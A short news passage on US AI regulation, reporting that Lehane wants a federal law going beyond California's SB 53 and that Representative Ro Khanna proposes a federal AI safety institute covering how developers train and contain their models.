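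Lehane wants a federal law that goes further than SB 53 by requiring testing as well as the cybersecurity protections. In August he expected a national law in early 2027, under a new Congress, but by September he was urging Congress to act before it adjourned. Representative Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047 and told Mission Local he didn't regret it, wants a federal AI safety institute to regulate reinforcement learning. His proposal would cover how developers train their models as well as how they contain them.
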